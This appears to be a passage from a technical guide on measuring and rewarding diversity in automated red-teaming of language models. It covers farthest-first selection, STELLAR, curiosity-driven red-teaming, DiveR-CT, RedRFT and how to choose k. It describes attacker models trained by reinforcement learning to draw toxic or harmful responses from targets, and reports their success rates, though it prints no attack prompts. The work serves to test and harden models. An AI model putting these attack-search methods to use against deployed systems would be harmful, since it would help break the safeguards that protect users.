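*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures novelty and diversity separately. Its novelty score is an attack's distance from known starting prompts and public benchmark patterns. Its diversity score describes the whole set of attacks and must reach a minimum level. Without this minimum, the diversity score fell from 0.81 to 0.42, the number of vulnerabilities found in the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 47 to 39, and the number of new attack patterns fell from 12 to 6. These are small numbers from one target model, but they suggest that a search without a diversity requirement can waste effort on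 variants of what it has already found.

A diverse set of test cases can still miss whole categories. When Wei and colleagues dropped the requirement that attacks cover all six of their threat categories but kept the diversity requirement, diversity stayed at 0.78, but the system found vulnerabilities in only two categories. A team that needs results for every category should set a quota for each and diversify the attacks within each category.

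### Farthest-first selection

To avoid picking near-copies, a team can rescore the candidates after each pick. For this to work, the reference set must consist of tests, including those just picked. If it were the candidate pool, picking a candidate would not change any candidate's score, because every candidate is already in the pool. The team should also use k = 1, because with k = 5 a near-copy of the latest pick would still score high, as its fifth-nearest test would be about as far away as before.

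The resulting procedure is farthest-first selection:

1. Start with the past tests. If there are none, start with any one prompt, such as the most isolated in the pool.
2. For each candidate, record the distance to the nearest test.
3. Pick the candidate with the largest recorded distance.
4. Add it to the tests. For each remaining candidate, compute the distance to the new pick and keep the smaller of that number and the recorded one.
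5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

On the original ten points with no past tests, the procedure can start with 6.2. It then picks −0.1, the farthest point at a distance of 6.3, followed by 11.0, which is 4.8 from its nearest pick. After that, the recorded distances in the crowded family are 1.0 or less, and the procedure picks 3 (at 3.1) and then 1 (at 1.1). Every point is now within 1.0 of a selected test. Ranking by r_2 would have selected 2 instead of 11.0, which would have left 11.0 at a distance of 4.8 from the nearest test.

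The covering radius is the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest test. Finding the set of b prompts with the smallest possible covering radius is computationally very hard, but farthest-first selection never gives a radius more than twice the smallest. To see why, let R be the covering radius after b farthest-first picks. These picks and the farthest remaining candidate make b + 1 prompts that are all at least R from one another and from the past tests. In the best possible selection, with radius R*, each of these prompts lies within R* of a past test or a newly chosen one. If any of them is within R* of a past test, R cannot exceed R*. Otherwise, all b + 1 prompts are within R* of one of only b newly chosen tests, so two of them must be within R* of the same test. Those two are at most 2R* apart, so R cannot exceed 2R*.

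Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the method to choose which images people should label to train a classifier. They call their approach core-set selection, because it looks for a small set on which a model learns nearly as well as on the whole collection. Their main theorem puts an upper bound on the difference between the model's average error on the labelled images and on all images, and the bound shrinks with the covering radius. The theorem, unlike the method's guarantee about distances, assumes that similar inputs lead to similar results. A red team cannot count on that, since a model may refuse a request but answer a slightly reworded version.

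In Sener and Savarese's experiments on three image-classification tasks, their method did better than random choice and every other method they tried. Choosing cluster centres was not effective, probably because the initial random sample already covered the dense regions where the centres lie. Farthest-first selection reaches the thinly populated regions, but it also picks corrupted text, stray symbols and other outliers far from normal prompts. To deal with outliers, Sener and Savarese refined their method so that it could leave up to 1 point in 10,000 uncovered. This is risky for a red team, because the points left out may be the rare prompts it is looking for. Reading the first few dozen picks and deleting the meaningless ones is safer.

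Choosing 500 prompts from 50,000 requires computing only about 25 million distances, plus those to any past tests. Comparing every pair in the pool requires about 1.25 billion.

### Leaving failures out of the reference set

*Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) applies a similar method to 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with a slot for changing input. At each step, the method draws a random sample from the remaining inputs and runs the one whose nearest past test is farthest away. An ordering scores higher the earlier its failures appear. The most promising distance measure, based on how well two texts compress together, scored 7% higher than random order on average and up to 34% higher on a single task. Distances between Sentence-BERT embeddings gave uneven results, scoring 61.6 against 51.0 for random order on an arithmetic task but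 36.5 against 48.8 on a task about adjective order.

Yoon and colleagues also propose leaving failed tests out of the reference set. Testers normally include them because a second failure close to the first probably has the same cause. But in a language-model application, several similar failures can help a developer see the pattern behind them. If the reference set contains only passed tests, a candidate near a known failure keeps its high score, and the search moves away from regions where the system behaves well. A red team might use all its tests as the reference set while looking for new weaknesses, then only the passed ones to find out how far a particular weakness extends.

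### Novelty search

Farthest-first selection chooses from a fixed pool, whereas novelty search, a method from evolutionary computation, creates new candidates by altering and combining earlier ones. It rewards candidates only for being different, not for getting closer to a goal. It measures sparseness as the mean neighbour distance, m_k, using the current generation and an archive of earlier candidates as the reference set. A candidate joins the archive permanently if its sparseness exceeds a minimum when it first appears. As the archive grows, repeating an earlier discovery earns less reward. A simulated robot learning to walk, for instance, first earns rewards for falling over in new ways. Once the archive contains many kinds of fall, the robot has to stay upright for longer to do something new.

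Novelty search measures the distance between behaviours, such as where a robot ends up in a maze, rather than between the programs that produced them. The equivalent in red-teaming would be to embed the target's responses instead of the prompts. Two very different prompts that receive the same refusal would then count as repeats. But the team can measure this distance only after running both prompts, so it cannot use the distance to choose which untested prompts to run. The distance is more useful for guiding a search that writes new prompts, and some attacker models receive novelty rewards of this kind.

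### Searching for diverse failures

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for tests that cause failures. It describes each test as a combination of features, such as topic, politeness and spelling errors, and a language model turns the combination into a message. The search then alters and recombines the tests that came closest to causing a failure. On average it found 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods, but it concentrated on the regions where it had already found the most.

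Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, added diversity as a second goal. The new version, STELLAR-D, keeps an archive of failures. It defines the diversity of a test x as the smallest embedding distance from x to any failure in the archive:

diversity(x) = min dist(x, t), over all failures t in the archive

STELLAR-D adds a new failure to its archive only if it is more than a set distance (0.2 in the experiments) from every failure already there. The search moves away from weaknesses it has already found because it measures distance only to failures, whereas Yoon and colleagues measure it only to passed tests. STELLAR-D also replaces some of its least successful tests with random new ones. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one farthest from the archive, much like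 farthest-first selection.

The experiments covered a safety test of standalone language models, two navigation assistants and two car-control assistants, with more than a million tests in all. Increasing diversity reduced the number of failures found. In the safety test, two-hour runs of STELLAR found 207 failures on average across six models, compared with 115 for STELLAR-D, 120 for STELLAR-DS and 77 for random sampling.

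To compare variety, Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures from all the methods into clusters, drew an equal number of failures from each method, and counted the share of clusters that each sample reached:

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test | 50% | 60% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 75% | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, industrial | 94% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
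| Car control, open-source | 47% | 47% | 50% | 54% |
| Car control, industrial | 95% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Average | 72% | 77% | 78% | 78% |

With the diversity goal, STELLAR recovered most of the variety it had lost by concentrating on known failures. On average, its test cases were about as varied as those from random sampling, and it usually found more failures. Random sampling was a stronger baseline here than it would be in many red-teaming pools, because it drew evenly from the possible combinations of features. In a pool with large families of near-identical prompts, a random draw would mostly return prompts from those families.

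The number of clusters only approximates the number of different faults. Sorokin and colleagues asked a BMW expert to review clusters of failures from the industrial car-control system. The expert merged related clusters into six types of failure, such as ignoring part of a request or confirming a change the system had not made. So some of the extra clusters that a diverse search reaches may be the same fault in a different setting.

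## How automated red-teaming uses neighbour distances

An attacker model rewarded only for success tends to repeat the same few attacks, so a pool of 50,000 generated prompts may contain far fewer different tests. To encourage variety, developers can use neighbour distances during training to give the attacker an extra reward for prompts that are far from those it has already written. Researchers also use these distances after training to measure how varied the attacks were.

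### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Many attacker models are trained by reinforcement learning, which makes them more likely to write prompts that the judge scores highly. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, gave two reasons why this leads to repetition. Training reinforces the first few prompts that work until the attacker writes little else, and the attacker earns no extra reward for finding new ones. They also tried simpler remedies than rewarding novelty. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes word choices more random, increased variety, but much less than a novelty reward did. A heavier penalty for departing from the original model also increased variety, but the attacker then succeeded less often.

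The arithmetic of group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, makes the problem easy to see. The attacker writes a group of attacks for one harmful request. Each attack gets a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the method compares that reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. These values are the same whether the four successes are four different ideas or four rewordings of one idea.

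### How much variety an attacker loses

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of diversity in three training runs. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, and it received a reward only for successful attacks. The target, Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini, was also trained to refuse attacks that had worked. Each run had twelve rounds, and each round updated the attacker twice and the target once.

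To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that it had not trained on, and calculated the mean cosine distance between attacks on the same request. Dividing the total for the trained attacker by the total for the untrained one gives the share of the original spread that the attacker kept:

spread kept = (sum of mean distances after training) / (sum of mean distances before training)

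This is an average over all pairs of attacks on a request, so it is not a nearest-neighbour measure. Tava counted an attacker as narrower if the whole 95% confidence interval was below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective. All three runs met that standard after twelve rounds:

| Run | Spread kept | Spread kept, attacks of similar length | Requests where the first attack succeeded, before and after |
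|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4%, 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0%, 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0%, 77% |

The success rates are for attacks on the untrained target, so they measure how much the attacker improved against a fixed target. The share of near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, rose from less than 5% to between 13% and 21%.

In two of the runs, variety rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times the original spread before declining. None of the runs met the standard after four or eight rounds. A team that checks variety only early in training could conclude that its attacker has no problem.

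The third column of the table compares pairs of similar length, to address a possible distortion from text length. The attacks grew longer during training, to about twice their original length in two runs, and longer texts tend to have embeddings that are closer together. Even before training, the mean distance was about 0.25 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 for the longest third. When Tava compared pairs of similar length, the estimated loss fell from nearly 40% of the original spread to about 30%. The confidence intervals for these figures all include losses smaller than 25%, but they exclude zero loss. The check is rough, because Tava added it after fixing the design, and in two runs nearly all the later pairs fell into the longest of three length bands. The decision to stop training came after Tava had seen promising intermediate results, which may make the final figures look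 more certain than they are. There is good evidence that the spread narrowed, but the exact amount is less clear.

Prompt length can also affect selection. If short prompts have more scattered embeddings, they will tend to get higher isolation scores than long ones. A team can check for this by comparing the lengths of its top-ranked prompts with those in the rest of the pool.

### Where the narrowing starts

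Attackers may lose diversity because the target learns to refuse most attacks, leaving only a few that work. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by training an attacker against a target that never changed. This attacker narrowed sooner, keeping 0.50 of its original spread after 12 updates, compared with 0.89 for an attacker whose target also trained. After 24 updates the two were almost level, at 0.52 and 0.55. Halving the attacker's learning rate slowed the decline, but its spread still ended at 0.71 of the original.

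Successful attacks were less varied than the full set at all 72 attacker updates in the three earlier runs, including the first. Tava also matched each new attack with its nearest neighbour among the attacker's previous attempts at the same request. When that neighbour had succeeded, the new attack succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often. Successes therefore tend to lie near one another in embedding space, and rewarding success alone probably draws the attacker towards them. By the end of the run in which both models trained, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words.

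Each version of the experiment had only one run, and runs with identical settings differed noticeably in the first few updates. Tava also did not test a different reward, which would have shown more directly whether the reward is the cause.

Other ways to measure variety can miss this kind of narrowing. Tava sorted the attacks into broad families, and in one run the attacks became more evenly spread across families while those within the same family moved closer together. A measure based on shared three-word sequences hardly changed, because even attacks with the same opening shared few of those sequences. Embedding distances from one encoder did show the narrowing, but the result has not been confirmed with a second encoder.

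### Rewarding distance from every past prompt

Hong and colleagues called their solution curiosity-driven red-teaming. The attacker still earns a reward for toxic responses, but it also earns one for randomness in its choice of words and two for novelty. One novelty reward is for sharing few word sequences with past prompts. The other uses embeddings and is higher when a prompt has low cosine similarity to everything the attacker has written so far:

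reward(x) = −[cos(x, x₁) + cos(x, x₂) + … + cos(x, x_t)]

where x₁ to x_t are the past prompts.

The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. In one task, it added a few words to the start of a film review to make the target continue the review with toxic text. With the novelty rewards, it succeeded about as often as an attacker trained only for success, and its prompts were much more varied. When writing instructions for a chatbot, it also succeeded more often than the attacker trained only for success. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful prompts are harder to find in that task, so exploring helps more.

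Rewarding the attacker for drawing varied responses from the target, which corresponds to embedding responses instead of prompts, produced less varied prompts than rewarding variety in the prompts themselves. This is because an attacker can get different responses from prompts much like those it has already used. The word-sequence reward by itself improved variety in both wording and embeddings, so the gains don't come from embedding distance alone. The full combination of rewards worked best.

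The small attacker also found 196 prompts that drew responses from Llama 2 that a classifier labelled toxic. Llama 2 is a much larger model and was trained to avoid toxicity. This result deserves some caution, because an attacker that explores widely will also find inputs on which the classifier is wrong. The four examples in the main text are harmless questions with confused answers, such as the claim that college football isn't a real activity, yet the classifier gave the answers toxicity probabilities of 51% to 94%.

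### Why average similarity stops working

The embedding reward has a weakness that gets worse as the history grows. Suppose u is the embedding of a new prompt and v₁ to v_t are those of the past prompts, all with length 1. The cosine of two such vectors is their dot product, so the average similarity is

(1/t) × (u·v₁ + u·v₂ + … + u·v_t) = u·c

where c = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_t) / t is the centroid of the history. The reward compares the new prompt with this one vector, however many past prompts there are. It contains no information about which regions are crowded and which are empty. The highest reward goes to a prompt that points as directly away from the centroid as possible, even if the attacker has already written hundreds of prompts there.

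As a result, repeating an outlier costs almost nothing. If the outlier's average similarity to the original history is s, then after m copies have joined the history it is

(t × s + m) / (t + m)

Suppose the history contains 10,000 prompts. An ordinary new prompt has an average similarity of 0.20 to them, and an outlier has an average similarity of 0. Suppose also that the mean similarity to the 16 nearest past prompts is 0.70 for the ordinary prompt and 0.30 for the outlier. Each time the attacker repeats the outlier, its scores change as follows:

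| Copies already in the history | Average similarity to all past prompts | Mean similarity to the 16 nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.0016 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.1667 | 1.00 |

If the score is an average over the whole history, the attacker can repeat the outlier 2,000 times before it scores no better than the ordinary prompt, whose average has also fallen to 0.1667 by then. Ten copies are enough to make the outlier score worse than the ordinary prompt when the score uses only the 16 nearest neighbours.

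The formula from Hong and colleagues uses a sum instead of an average. This multiplies every similarity by the number of past prompts, so the two prompts still score equally at 2,000 copies. The word-sequence reward discourages exact copies, but an attacker can avoid much of that penalty by rewording a prompt without changing its meaning.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified the problem in *DiveR-CT* and proved that when an attacker follows a prompt with a near-copy of it, the average-similarity reward can fall by at most about 2/(t + 1), where t is the number of past prompts. With 10,000 past prompts, that is 0.0002. They also plotted the average embedding of each batch of prompts. In the curiosity-driven runs, this average moved mainly in one direction, as one would expect from a reward for moving away from a centroid.

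### Rewarding distance from the nearest past prompts

DiveR-CT replaces the average over the whole history with an average over the k nearest past prompts:

reward(x) = −(1/k) × [cos(x, x₁) + … + cos(x, x_k)]

where x₁ to x_k are now the past prompts most similar to x, and k is 16. Adding 1 to this reward gives the mean cosine distance to the 16 nearest neighbours. It is therefore the mean neighbour distance with the attacker's own past prompts as the reference set, much like the sparseness measure in novelty search. As an attacker repeats itself, the copies replace more distant prompts among the 16 neighbours, and the reward drops to nearly its minimum within 16 steps.

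The neighbour reward takes more computation than average similarity. A program can calculate average similarity from a running total of the past embeddings, but it has to search the history to find neighbours. In the main experiments, that history grew to 512,000 prompts per run.

DiveR-CT also changes the reward for success. Previous attackers received a higher reward for more toxic responses, whereas DiveR-CT sets a target for the average toxicity score. When the attacker falls short, training puts more weight on toxicity. Once it reaches the target, that weight falls and the novelty rewards have more influence. Zhao and colleagues argue that a red team has little reason to prefer a response with a toxicity score of 0.96 to one with 0.83.

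The main experiments used small GPT-2 models as both attacker and target, with three runs per method. An attacker can easily produce varied prompts if few of them need to work, so Zhao and colleagues adjusted the methods to reach similar success rates before comparing variety:

| Success rate, curiosity-driven and DiveR-CT | Semantic diversity, curiosity-driven | Semantic diversity, DiveR-CT | Mean cosine distance, curiosity-driven | Mean cosine distance, DiveR-CT |
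|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87%, 87% | 0.076 | 0.110 | 0.360 | 0.378 |
| 69%, 69% | 0.084 | 0.123 | 0.363 | 0.391 |
| 44%, 49% | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.402 |

An attacker trained only for success reached 89%, but its semantic diversity was 0.010 and its mean distance was 0.031.

DiveR-CT's advantage looks much larger in semantic diversity than in mean distance because the two measures respond differently to repetition. The semantic diversity figure is a Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different items a set contains. A set of 100 prompts made up of 50 copies each of two prompts whose embeddings are at right angles has a mean pairwise distance of about 0.5 and a Vendi score of 2. A set of 100 different prompts, each with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to all the others, has about the same mean distance but a Vendi score of about 19. An attacker that switches between two or three distant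 templates can therefore have a high mean distance but very little variety. The published scores are on a smaller scale than those in this example, so they are useful only for comparing methods.

The neighbour reward's share of the improvement is harder to determine, because DiveR-CT also changed how the attacker earns credit for success. The most informative comparison adds the neighbour reward to the curiosity-driven attacker and leaves the rest of its training unchanged. That attacker's semantic diversity was 0.102 at a 48% success rate, compared with 0.083 at 44% for the original curiosity-driven attacker and 0.128 at 49% for the full DiveR-CT. By these figures, the neighbour reward accounts for about two-fifths of the improvement, but that share is uncertain because the standard error of the 0.083 figure alone is 0.017, almost as large as the 0.019 gain from the neighbour reward.

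Further results suggest the extra variety was useful. Zhao and colleagues trained copies of the target to refuse the attacks each method had found. The copies trained on DiveR-CT's attacks resisted three outside collections of attacks better than those trained on curiosity-driven attacks. DiveR-CT's attacks were also more varied and succeeded more often than the curiosity-driven method's against two larger Llama models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. These results reflect both changes to the training, so they don't isolate the effect of the neighbour reward.

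### Scoring density when the history is complete

A novelty reward measures how unusual a prompt was when the attacker wrote it, which can differ greatly from how unusual it is at the end of the run. Suppose the ten points from the earlier example are added one at a time, from lowest to highest. When 10.0 is added, its two nearest neighbours are 6.2 and 3, so its r_2 is 7.0. Once the rest of its crowded family has been added, its r_2 falls to 0.2. If a researcher adds up the novelty rewards from training, the first member of every large family will count as a rare discovery.

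Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, a benchmark for attackers trained by reinforcement learning, therefore recalculate every score once the history is complete. In effect, this changes the measure from novelty at the time of writing to rarity in the final pool. They define a prompt's diversity as minus the logarithm of its k-nearest-neighbour density:

diversity(x) = −ln density(x), with density(x) ≈ k / (n × r_k^d)

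where n is the number of prompts in the history and d is the number of dimensions. (The formula leaves out the constant c_d from the volume of a ball, which is the same for every prompt.) Expanding the logarithm gives

diversity(x) ≈ d × ln r_k + ln(n/k)

Zheng and colleagues drop the terms that are the same for every prompt and simplify the score to ln r_k, which ranks prompts in the same order as r_k.

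The logarithm matters when scores are summed or used as rewards. Doubling the distance r_k from a prompt to its k-th neighbour raises the score by 0.69, whether the distance goes from 0.05 to 0.10 or from 0.5 to 1.0. If the score were r_k itself, the second change would raise it ten times as much as the first. The logarithm therefore gives an attacker a strong incentive to move away from near-copies and a weaker one to seek extreme outliers. A prompt with k exact copies scores minus infinity, which is another reason to remove duplicates first.

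The average of −ln density over all the prompts estimates their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. Within a limited region, entropy is highest when the prompts cover the region evenly.

RedRFT also uses a classifier to detect gibberish prompts and leaves them out of both the success and diversity results. A meaningless string of characters may be far from every real prompt, so without this filter an attacker could raise its diversity score by writing nonsense.

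Zheng and colleagues compared five existing methods using the same underlying training code. GPT-2 was the attacker, the targets were also small GPT-2 models, and each run had 50,000 queries. They ranked the methods by multiplying each prompt's toxicity by its diversity and adding up the results for prompts that passed the gibberish filter. No method scored above 0.5, which they take as a sign that there is much room for improvement. Methods that set a limit on gibberish, including DiveR-CT, did better than those that treated it as one more term in the reward.

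They then used the log-density score as a reward, in place of DiveR-CT's average over neighbours. The new attacker beat the existing methods by a large margin at adding words to film reviews, but did only about as well as them at writing instructions. Even the first result may overstate the new reward's advantage, because the combined measure, toxicity multiplied by diversity, includes the same diversity score on which the attacker trained. Adding a constant to every diversity score would also change these products, and could change which method wins, even though the prompts would keep the same diversity ranking.

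### Distance to the nearest prompt as a check

Researchers can also use neighbour distances to study attacks from a system that did not use them as a novelty reward. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful requests from the point of view of a persona, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. They wanted to know whether personas could make attacks more successful without making them less varied. Their main measure of variety was the share of words that prompts had in common. They supplemented it with two embedding distances, one to the nearest prompt (Distance_Nearest) and one to the original request (Distance_Seed).

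Across six target models, attacks without personas succeeded 15% of the time and had a word-diversity score of 0.59. One fixed expert persona raised the success rate to 26% and left diversity almost unchanged at 0.58. Another lowered diversity to 0.55 because its prompts repeatedly covered the same subject. Attacks using either persona were about as far from the original requests as attacks without personas. A rewriting method can therefore move every prompt far from the original request and still make the prompts more alike. Generating a new expert persona to suit each request gave a better balance between success and diversity, with a success rate of 22% and a diversity score of 0.63.

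Deng and colleagues use Distance_Nearest only for additional analysis, so their conclusions about variety depend mainly on word overlap. Tava's results suggest that word-overlap measures need to be supplemented with embedding-based ones, because attacks can become more similar in meaning while their wording still looks varied.

### Reward, selection and measurement

The evidence is strongest for using neighbour distances as a reward during generation. DiveR-CT and RedRFT both tested this directly, and each found that the reward helped in at least one setting. However, the main experiments used models far smaller than current chatbots, and neither study shows how well the reward would work with a large modern attacker. Developers who try it should combine it with a gibberish filter and check the results with a second encoder. An attacker trained against one encoder may learn to write prompts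 that the encoder places far apart but a human reader would consider the same.

Selecting prompts from a fixed pool differs from generating them because the prompts already exist, so the score cannot influence what anyone writes. A pool of human prompts will also contain no text designed to exploit the encoder. DiveR-CT and RedRFT did not test whether the most isolated prompts in such a pool make better tests. Yoon and colleagues' experiment on prompt templates came closer to testing this, and Sentence-BERT distances gave uneven results.

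Tava's comparison of nearest neighbours also shows a drawback of selecting only for novelty. An attack was more likely to succeed if its nearest earlier attack had succeeded, but a ranking by distance from all past tests would put such attacks near the bottom. If this pattern holds outside Tava's experiments, a team that wants to find as many failures as possible should run some of its tests near known failures. It can do this by removing successful attacks from the reference set, as Yoon and colleagues proposed for failed tests.

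After a run, neighbour distances can reveal clusters of near-copies that an average over all pairs can hide. Comparing attackers fairly requires the same encoder, the same k and the same number of prompts from each. The number matters because neighbours get closer as a pool grows. With ten times as many prompts, r_k shrinks by a factor of 10^(1/d), or about 21% in ten dimensions. An attacker with 5,000 successful prompts could therefore look more repetitive than one with 500, even if both sets came from the same distribution. Drawing random samples of equal size from each attacker's successes avoids this.

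## Choosing k

A small k makes an isolation score depend on a handful of neighbours, and so partly on chance. A large k brings in prompts from other groups, which blurs the differences the score should measure. The ten points on a line show how much the choice can matter:

| k | r_k of 6.2 | r_k of −0.1 | r_k of 10.1 | Rank of 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
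| 3 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 9 | 6.3 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 10 |

The point 6.2 drops from first to fourth between k = 3 and k = 4 because the loose group has four members. Each member has three neighbours inside the group, so its fourth is outside. At k = 9, r_k is the distance to the farthest point in the pool, which is smallest for a point in the middle. The score then behaves much like distance from the centroid, and the most isolated point ranks last.

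### Noise at small k

Suppose the reference set is a random sample from a smooth distribution. The ball around x that just reaches its k-th neighbour contains some share of the total probability, and that share varies from sample to sample. Zhao and Lai give its exact distribution in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*. When k is much smaller than the sample size, the share typically varies by about 1/√k of its average, which is 100% at k = 1, 25% at k = 16 and 10% at k = 100.

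The density estimate has roughly the same relative error, although the error is larger when k is very small. At k = 1, the average of the usual estimate is infinite, because a reference point occasionally falls very close to x. Zhao and Lai replace k with k − 1 in the formula, which corrects the average for k of 2 or more. This multiplies every estimate by the same factor, so it doesn't affect a ranking.

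A small k can pick out extreme cases, but noise often makes it rank moderately unusual prompts in the wrong order. Suppose prompt A's region has half the density of prompt B's, and the density is even around each prompt. The chance that A correctly gets the higher r_k is 67% at k = 1, 86% at k = 5 and 97% at k = 16. If A's region has a tenth of the density of B's, the chance is already 91% at k = 1.

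### Blur at large k

The estimate at x is an average over the whole ball. A red team wants to rank sparse regions, and Zhao and Lai point out that this averaging causes the most trouble there, because the ball has to be large to reach k neighbours and the density inside it is far from even.

A large k also hides differences within small groups. If a pool contains 20 prompts on a rare topic, each has only 19 neighbours on that topic. At k = 50, at least 31 of its neighbours must come from other topics, so r_50 mostly reflects how far the topic is from the rest of the pool and is a poor guide to which of the 20 prompts is most unusual.

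*Optimal Recovery of Local Truth* gives the classical conditions for avoiding both problems as the sample size n grows. The value of k must keep increasing to reduce the noise, while k/n must fall towards zero to shrink the ball. These conditions still allow a very wide range of k for any particular pool.

### Near-copies can hide a rare attack

Suppose a pool contains m near-copies of one rare attack. Each copy has m − 1 others close by, so its r_k is tiny whenever k is at most m − 1. Every copy then looks as crowded as a member of a common family, even if the attack is unlike anything else in the pool, an effect statisticians call masking.

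For example, the four prompts at 30.0 to 30.3 took the top four places at k = 4, but at k = 3 they score only 0.2 or 0.3 and all rank below the loose group. No value of k puts exactly one of them near the top. Once k reaches the size of the group, the attack is no longer missed, but it appears near the top several times.

The mean neighbour distance changes more gradually with k than r_k does. If five test cases are near-copies of each other and their other neighbours are all about 0.8 away, r_k jumps from almost 0 at k = 4 to 0.8 at k = 5. The mean rises from almost 0 at k = 4 to 0.16 at k = 5 and 0.48 at k = 10. Using the mean therefore reduces the masking but doesn't remove it.

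Removing near-duplicates before scoring is better than raising k, because it leaves one copy that is scored by its distance to different test cases. Raising k only works if k is at least the number of copies in the largest group. That is reasonable when groups have five or ten members, but an attacker model can write a thousand versions of one template, and k = 1,000 would hide local differences in density across the rest of a pool of 10,000. Deduplication will miss some groups whose members differ by slightly more than the threshold, so a k somewhat above 1 is still useful.

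Masking matters less when the reference set consists of past tests, because a candidate with several near-copies among them has already been tried and should score low. One similar test is often enough to make a candidate a poor choice, which is why farthest-first selection uses k = 1. Masking is a risk again with user traffic, where one automated account that sends the same message hundreds of times can make a prompt look common even though only one user writes anything like it.

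### The textbook rate

Statistical theory does offer a formula for k. For a smooth density in more than two dimensions, Zhao and Lai bound the largest error anywhere by the sum of a noise term and a blur term. Leaving out constants and logarithms, these are

noise ≈ k^(−1/2) and blur ≈ (k/n)^(2/d)

Raising k reduces the first and increases the second. Setting them equal and solving for k gives

k ≈ n^(4/(d+4))

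Here d should be the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary, which is often far below the length of the vectors. The same formula also holds for two dimensions. Zhao and Lai also analyse densities whose slope is limited but whose curvature is not, and the balance then falls at n^(2/(d+2)). For a reference set of 10,000 prompts, the two formulas give:

| Intrinsic dimension | k from n^(4/(d+4)) | Noise at that k | k from n^(2/(d+2)) |
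|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 464 | 5% | 100 |
| 10 | 14 | 27% | 5 |
| 50 | 2 | 71% | 1 |

The best k falls quickly with dimension because the ball must extend much further to reach each additional neighbour. At 50 dimensions, even the best k gives a noisy estimate.

These numbers are a rough guide. The table shows that the choice of k depends heavily on the intrinsic dimension, which a team can only estimate, and on how smooth the density is, which it can't observe. Mistakenly using the number of coordinates in the embedding vectors as the intrinsic dimension would give k = 1 for any realistic pool.

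The formula also leaves out a constant that depends on the unknown density. Chen (2025), in *Lecture 6*, explains the same difficulty for kernel density estimation, a related method that smooths over a fixed distance instead of a fixed number of neighbours. The ideal amount of smoothing depends on the curvature of the density that the statistician is trying to estimate. A common shortcut is to assume the data follow a bell curve, but the original version often smooths too much and merges separate peaks. A pool of prompts with many topics has many peaks, so a similar shortcut for k would be risky.

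The formula also chooses k to minimise the largest absolute error in the density estimate, whereas a red team needs to rank the rarest prompts correctly. Zhao and Lai note that errors in the sparse tail hardly affect this maximum, because both the true density and the estimate are close to zero there. But estimating a density of 0.001 as 0.002 makes a prompt look twice as common as it is, even though the absolute error is small. The formula's k may therefore not be the best one for ranking rare prompts.

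### What comparisons of k have found

In automated red-teaming, the most direct evidence comes from DiveR-CT, which rewards an attacker model for distance from its nearest past prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained versions that used 1 neighbour, 16 neighbours or the entire history, with three runs of each:

| Neighbours | Success rate | Semantic diversity | Mean cosine distance | Diversity of word sequences |
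|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.113 ± 0.001 | 0.388 ± 0.013 | 0.899 ± 0.071 |
| 16 | 69% | 0.123 ± 0.012 | 0.391 ± 0.022 | 0.964 ± 0.014 |
| All | 69% | 0.117 ± 0.009 | 0.411 ± 0.012 | 0.896 ± 0.055 |

The version with 16 neighbours had the best semantic diversity, but its leads of 0.010 and 0.006 are no larger than the spread of 0.012 between its own runs. The version that used the whole history did best on mean cosine distance, as expected, because its reward was almost the same quantity. These results weakly support a moderate k, but Zhao and colleagues tried nothing between 16 neighbours and the entire history.

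Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) searched a much wider range of k in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. To detect images unlike any that a classifier had trained on, they took each image's embedding from the classifier's second-to-last layer, scaled it to length 1, and measured r_k to the training images. They classed an image as unfamiliar if its r_k exceeded a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

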